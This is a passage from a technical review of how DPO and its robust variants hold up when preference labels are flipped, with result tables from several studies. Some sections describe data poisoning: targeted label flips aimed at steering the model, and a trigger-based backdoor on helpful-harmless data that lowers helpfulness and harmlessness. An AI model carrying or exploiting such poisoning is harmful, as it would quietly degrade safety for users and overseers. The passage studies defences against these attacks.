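| Targeted flips | DPO | Trim-K | DPO with penalty | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
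| 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| 10% | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 20% | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.065 | 0.066 |
| 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |

Trimming alone made the damage worse when 10 percent or more of the labels were flipped. The penalty helped at 20 and 30 percent, but adding trimming to it made almost no difference, and Soft-Trim-K did no better. In another test with 20 percent of labels flipped, Yang and colleagues used the clean model to find the best K. For trimming alone, the best K on this dataset was zero in all three runs.

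Trimming did much better on SHP when the flips fell on the pairs with the highest scores, cutting the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. That test suits the method perfectly, because Trim-K then deletes exactly the flipped pairs. In the test with targeted flips, only 42 percent of the flips fell among the deleted pairs, and trimming alone raised the divergence from 0.289 to 0.335. Trimming combined with the penalty gave 0.118, slightly better than the 0.130 from the penalty alone.

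How far Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K move a model trained on clean data depends on K. At K = 0, both are identical to DPO. When the developer wrongly prepared for 30 percent flips on clean SHP data, Trim-K moved the model by 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K by 0.007. The penalty alone moved it by 0.069, more than randomly flipping 30 percent of the labels did.

All of these experiments trained weights on fixed text features from a small embedding model, and none trained a language model to write replies. In a full neural network, v changes as the model learns, so scores calculated at the start go out of date and the guarantee no longer applies. Yang and colleagues tried a network with eight hidden units on SHP and saw much the same pattern: trimming hurt by itself but helped when combined with the penalty. Recalculating the scores during training improved the results a little.

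### Losses designed for random flips

Yang and colleagues also tested rDPO and Dr. DPO on the SHP data. They set rDPO's flip rate to the true rate of 30 percent. The table again shows divergence from the clean DPO model.

| Loss | Random flips | Flips on highest-scoring pairs | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |

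rDPO was the best method against random flips, but against targeted ones it did almost four times as much damage as plain DPO. Its formula explains why. Under rDPO, a flip shifts the gradient by βv/(1 − 2ε), which at ε = 0.3 is 2.5 times the shift under DPO. This amplification restores the right preference when random flips have weakened it evenly, but it strengthens an attack whose flips all push the same way. Dr. DPO fails for a different reason. Once the model has learned the attacker's pattern, the correct labels are the ones that look implausible, and Dr. DPO discounts them, much as it did with length-based flips in dialogue.

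By the same calculation, cDPO would shrink each flip's shift to (1 − 2ε)βv, but it would also weaken what the model learns from correct labels. Yang and colleagues did not test it. WDPO and KLDPO, two losses designed for differences between training data and later use, held up better against targeted flips, with distances from the clean DPO model of 0.103 and 0.107. However, they were almost as far from that model when no labels had been flipped.

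Fu and colleagues found smaller differences between training methods when they combined flipped labels with a trigger on the helpful-harmless data, using Llama-2-7B. The trigger lowered helpfulness and harmlessness scores by an average of 30.0 points under DPO, 28.6 under rDPO and 22.7 under IPO. The trigger affected IPO least, but IPO's scores without the trigger differed more from those of a model trained on clean data, by an average of 11.6 points compared with 6.5 for DPO.

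## Whether the findings hold for larger models and other data

Most experiments with random flips on film reviews and dialogue used models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. Newer experiments, which use other datasets and models of up to 12 billion parameters, confirm that random flips damage DPO more as the flip rate rises. But in these experiments the corrected losses repair less of the damage than rDPO did on film reviews, and their ranking changes from study to study.

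### Conversations in 35 languages

Fujisawa and colleagues tested four losses on OASST1, which contains 18,000 messages from multi-turn conversations in 35 languages. They flipped 40 percent of the training labels and trained two 2024 models, Ministral-8B and NeMo-12B. To save memory, they stored the models' weights at lower precision and used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table shows win rates.

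| Method | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

rDPO's large lead on film reviews in Chowdhury's experiment disappears here, where it does slightly worse than uncorrected DPO at the same flip rate. The unrounded Ministral figures are all multiples of 1/312, which suggests 312 test prompts. If so, rDPO won on two fewer prompts than DPO, and Hölder-DPO won on eight more than Dr. DPO. The margin of error on each win rate would be more than 5 percentage points, so the ranking on Ministral alone could easily be chance. It is more believable because the methods rank the same way on NeMo-12B.

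Apart from β and γ, the experiments used the default settings of TRL, a training library. rDPO may therefore have assumed a flip rate close to zero, which would make it nearly identical to DPO. The table also has no run on unflipped labels, so it ranks the methods without showing how much the flipped labels reduced performance.

### Reversing suspect labels

Where Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO only discount implausible labels, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, train partly on the opposite label. Their method treats each label as clean, flipped or tied, where a tie means that the pair says too little about which response is better. It first standardises the pair's margin z, using running estimates of the average and standard deviation:

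s = (z − average margin) / standard deviation

A high s shifts weight to the clean state, a low s to the flipped state, and an s near zero to the tied state. With the three weights adding up to 1, the corrected loss is

q_clean · L(z) + q_flip · L(−z) + q_tie · log(1 + e^|z|)

The last term is smallest at z = 0, so it discourages a large margin in either direction. Training uses ordinary DPO for the first 7 percent of steps, then mixes in the corrected loss, most strongly for pairs with one dominant state. Because the formula subtracts the average margin, a pair that the model ranks as labelled, but with a below-average margin, can still count as evidence of a flip.

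The main comparison covers 57 combinations of training data, model and benchmark, using three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. None of these runs adds flipped preference labels to the data. Each method trained with LoRA for one pass through the data, and a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, compared its responses with those of DPO trained on the same data. A score of 50 means no difference from DPO. ROPO, a competing method, gives uncertain pairs less weight and periodically filters out suspect ones.

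| Training data | Combinations | PLC-DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 21 | 60.7 | 45.4 | 50.2 | 59.6 |
| Golden HH | 15 | 74.3 | 78.9 | 52.7 | 39.0 |
| Nectar | 14 | 50.6 | 49.2 | 48.5 | 34.6 |
| ORPO-mix | 7 | 50.2 | 48.1 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| All | 57 | 60.5 | 55.5 | 50.3 | 46.7 |

The overall lead of 5 points is an average over datasets with very different results. PLC-DPO matched DPO on Nectar and ORPO-mix, so it neither hurt nor improved clean-data results there. rDPO came second overall only because of Golden HH, and without that dataset its average falls to about 47. It is also unclear which method the rDPO row represents, because the list of baselines credits it to a paper on controlling response length instead of to Chowdhury and colleagues.

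Flipping labels changed the results on Nectar and ORPO-mix. With 30 percent of labels flipped, PLC-DPO won 72.3 percent of comparisons on Nectar and 69.5 percent on ORPO-mix against DPO trained on the same flipped labels. ROPO won nearly as many, at 69.3 and 68.7 percent, but it had won only 25.9 percent on the unflipped Nectar data. Choosing ROPO as a precaution would therefore have made a developer's model much worse if the labels were good.

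Cho, Ahn and Yun also replaced up to 30 percent of UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose two responses had equal scores. PLC-DPO's lead over DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. In a separate ablation without added ties, however, removing the tied state lowered the average win rate only from 59.0 to 57.6 percent, while removing the flipped state lowered it to 51.6 percent.

Some of the most striking results are based on few prompts. On the Vicuna benchmark, PLC-DPO trained with 20 percent of labels flipped won 71 percent of comparisons against DPO trained on clean labels, but Vicuna has only 80 prompts, so the margin of error is about 10 points. Retraining can also change the win rate. When the researchers trained DPO with three random seeds and compared the results with one fixed DPO model, the average Vicuna win rate was 41 percent instead of the expected 50.

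### An independent rerun

In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) reran PLC-DPO with its published recipe and evaluation code while testing their own method, RW-DPO. RW-DPO uses the flip-aware loss with a separate flip rate for each pair. A penalty keeps that rate at exactly zero unless the model contradicts the label strongly enough.

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for two passes over about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with three seeds per setting, and gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. The table shows win rates on 2,000 prompts against DPO trained on unflipped labels.

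| Method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

DPO loses 4 points with each of the first two increases in the flip rate and 7 with the third, so its curve steepens much as Gao's did. As on film reviews, rDPO does better than DPO, and cDPO does worse than both. But rDPO recovers only about a third of the points that DPO loses at a 30 percent flip rate.

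The rerun supports PLC-DPO's advantage over clean-label DPO but puts it at about 4 points, a more realistic figure than the 12 to 21 points in the Vicuna test. Still, it is strange that a method should lose no performance when 30 percent of the labels are flipped. If PLC-DPO worked by finding the flipped pairs, it should have put most of its correction on them. Luo and colleagues calculated how much weight its loss gave to reversed labels in the final model, and the share on flipped pairs was 10, 20 and 30 percent, exactly what random placement would produce. RW-DPO did somewhat better, with 26 to 51 percent of its correction on flipped pairs.

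Cho, Ahn and Yun had found more separation between flipped and untouched pairs. With 20 percent of pairs flipped at random, the flipped state had an average weight of 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on untouched ones. But when they flipped hard pairs instead, at rates of 5, 10 and 20 percent, the flipped state had less weight on flipped pairs than on untouched ones.

The total amount of reversal cannot explain the gain, because cDPO also gives a tenth of its weight to reversed labels at 10 percent flips, and it did worse than DPO. Both studies used Skywork-Reward-V2 as the judge, and its labels differed from 22.9 percent of the original UltraFeedback labels. When a pair whose label differed from the judge's was compared with one whose label matched, PLC-DPO gave more reversal weight to the differing label 78 percent of the time. The corrected models may therefore have beaten clean-label DPO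 partly by moving closer to the judge's labels. In a smaller check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, PLC-DPO still beat DPO by 56.75 to 43.25 percent on 200 prompts, but it was only a quarter of a point ahead of ROPO.

### GAPO and learned weights

Cho, Kim and Kim ran one test with noisy labels on a larger model for GAPO, their method, which held up best against length-based flips in dialogue. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with 20 percent of the preference labels flipped at random and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2. After the benchmark's correction for length, the win rates were 27.8 percent for GAPO, 27.4 percent for Dr. DPO and 25.1 percent for SimPO, a DPO variant that has no reference model and scores responses by their average log-probability per token.

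GAPO's lead over Dr. DPO is smaller than the standard deviation between its own training runs, which was 0.7 points on clean labels. Without the length correction the lead was 6.6 points, so GAPO's responses were probably longer. On clean labels GAPO had won 35.7 percent and SimPO 32.1, so the flipped labels lowered GAPO's win rate by 7.9 points and SimPO's by 7.0. Using GAPO did not reduce performance on clean data on this benchmark, though each training step takes about twice as long as with SimPO.

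*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, July 2026) proposes learning the pair weights. A small network takes the difference and the sum of a pair's two implicit rewards and outputs a weight. To train this network without trusted labels, the method translates prompts into Chinese and back, then favors weights that lead the language model to prefer the same response for both versions of the prompt.

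The researchers trained Llama-2-7B with LoRA on summaries of Reddit posts and on the helpful-harmless data. They used GPT-5.1 to compare 800 responses from each method with responses from DPO trained on the same flipped labels. The table gives wins minus losses as a percentage of all comparisons, which allows for ties. "Fixed weights" is the researchers' own control, which multiplies each pair's loss by σ(z).

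| Method | Summaries, 20% | 30% | 40% | Dialogue, 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | −22 | −24 | −15 | −21 | −21 | −9 |
| rDPO | 33 | 41 | 41 | 25 | 33 | 22 |
| Dr. DPO | 44 | 52 | 37 | 40 | 44 | 24 |
| Fixed weights | 44 | 53 | 37 | 45 | 49 | 20 |
| Learned weights | 48 | 53 | 50 | 45 | 61 | 24 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 5 points. Learned weights clearly beat Dr. DPO in two of the six columns: summaries with 40 percent of labels flipped and dialogue with 30 percent. Fixed weights give pairs almost the same relative influence as Dr. DPO does at its default setting, so the two should score almost identically, and on summaries they do. In dialogue with 40 percent flipped, the network hardly distinguished the labels, giving correct ones an average weight of 0.52 and flipped ones 0.50. The study used one seed. It also had no run without added flips, so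 any loss of performance on clean data is unknown.

### How the older methods rank

The next table ranks four methods by their results at the highest random flip rate in each study. "Yang" refers to the test on Reddit comments with fixed text features. That test measured distance from the clean model instead of text quality.

| Study | Model and data | Flips | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
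| Chowdhury and colleagues | GPT-2-large, film reviews | 40% | rDPO, DPO, cDPO |
| Wu and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B, dialogue | 40% | Dr. DPO, rDPO, DPO, cDPO |
| Fujisawa and colleagues | Ministral-8B and NeMo-12B, OASST1 | 40% | Dr. DPO, DPO, rDPO |
| Cho, Ahn and Yun | Qwen2.5-7B, Nectar and ORPO-mix | 30% | Dr. DPO, DPO, rDPO (possibly another method) |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, UltraFeedback | 30% | rDPO, DPO, cDPO |
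| Qu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, summaries | 40% | rDPO, Dr. DPO, DPO, cDPO |
| Qu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, dialogue | 40% | Dr. DPO, rDPO, DPO, cDPO |
| Yang and colleagues | Fixed features, Reddit comments | 30% | rDPO, DPO, Dr. DPO |

cDPO finishes below DPO wherever both appear. Dr. DPO beats DPO in every study that judged generated text, although by only 2 to 4 points on ORPO-mix and Nectar. rDPO beats DPO wherever the researchers are known to have given it the true flip rate. Its position relative to Dr. DPO varies, even between two tasks in the same study.

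Researchers generally tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. Qu and colleagues reported results for three confidence thresholds of their method on the tasks in their main comparison. They left Dr. DPO at its default setting, although Wu had found that its best setting changes with the flip rate. At the highest threshold, their method would have scored below Dr. DPO on summaries with 20 percent flips. Cho, Kim and Kim report GAPO with the perturbation size and batch setting that scored best on AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark they then used to compare it with other methods. The PLC-DPO team compared three presets and used the most aggressive one, but kept it fixed across all datasets. In a separate sweep, all 24 settings beat DPO.

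Luo and colleagues ran a fairer test in simulations with a known true preference, tuning every method on the same clean validation data. When labels were flipped at random, DPO's average error was 0.63 and those of the six corrected methods were between 0.38 and 0.41, so using a correction mattered far more than which one was used. When no labels were flipped, rDPO had an error of 0.45 if it assumed a positive flip rate, compared with 0.16 for DPO and 0.18 for RW-DPO.

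### Model size

A literature search found no experiment that trained several sizes of one modern language model at several flip rates. NeMo-12B scored 1 to 3 points higher than Ministral-8B with every loss on OASST1, but they are not two sizes of the same model, and neither has a clean run for comparison.

*ADPO* (2025) tests the effect of size directly, but only in small neural networks. Under heavy noise, standard DPO scored 0.42, 0.44 and 0.42 as the network grew to 256 hidden units, while a variant that anchors the model to its reference and uses soft labels rose from 0.52 to 0.72. The paper suggests DPO did not improve because larger networks memorise wrong labels. PLC-DPO's results are loosely consistent with this explanation. On UltraFeedback without added flips, its average win rate against DPO was about 54 percent with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 63 percent with the 7-billion-parameter version.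 This could be because wrong labels are easier to detect with a larger model, or because DPO benefits less from the extra size.

Im and Li's result suggests the opposite, since their 8-billion-parameter model tolerated flipped preference labels better than a 3-billion-parameter one under plain DPO. They trained all the weights, whereas most of the newer comparisons trained only LoRA's added matrices, which may leave the model less capacity to memorise individual flips.

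### PPO and AI-generated labels

None of the newer comparisons trained with PPO. The most direct evidence is still Chowdhury's film-review experiment, in which flipping 40 percent of the pairs lowered PPO's score about twice as much as DPO's, with one reported run for each. PPO could plausibly be either less or more robust than DPO. It keeps sampling new responses, so it can learn to produce text that a badly trained reward model overrates. But it also trains on scores for the model's own responses, including those absent from DPO's fixed pairs. Settling the question would take PPO and DPO runs from the same starting model on the same flipped pairs, compared at equal KL over several seeds.

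It is also unclear whether AI-generated labels contain more systematic errors than human ones. UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI model's ratings, and they disagree with Skywork-Reward-V2 in 22.9 percent of cases, close to the roughly 25 percent disagreement between reward models and Anthropic's human labels. Similar disagreement rates can result from very different patterns of error. An AI labeller's bias toward long answers would affect the whole dataset, much like the length-based flips in dialogue, while the individual biases of many human labellers may partly cancel out.

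The experiments on UltraFeedback do not test this difference, because they add random flips to the AI's labels. People also disagree about which response is better, and a single AI rating does not record that disagreement. In MultiPref, where several people judged each pair, annotators were unanimous on only 4,413 of 10,461 pairs. Having an AI label the unanimous pairs would show whether its disagreements with the annotators depend on a feature such as length. An experiment could then flip labels in that pattern and measure the harm.
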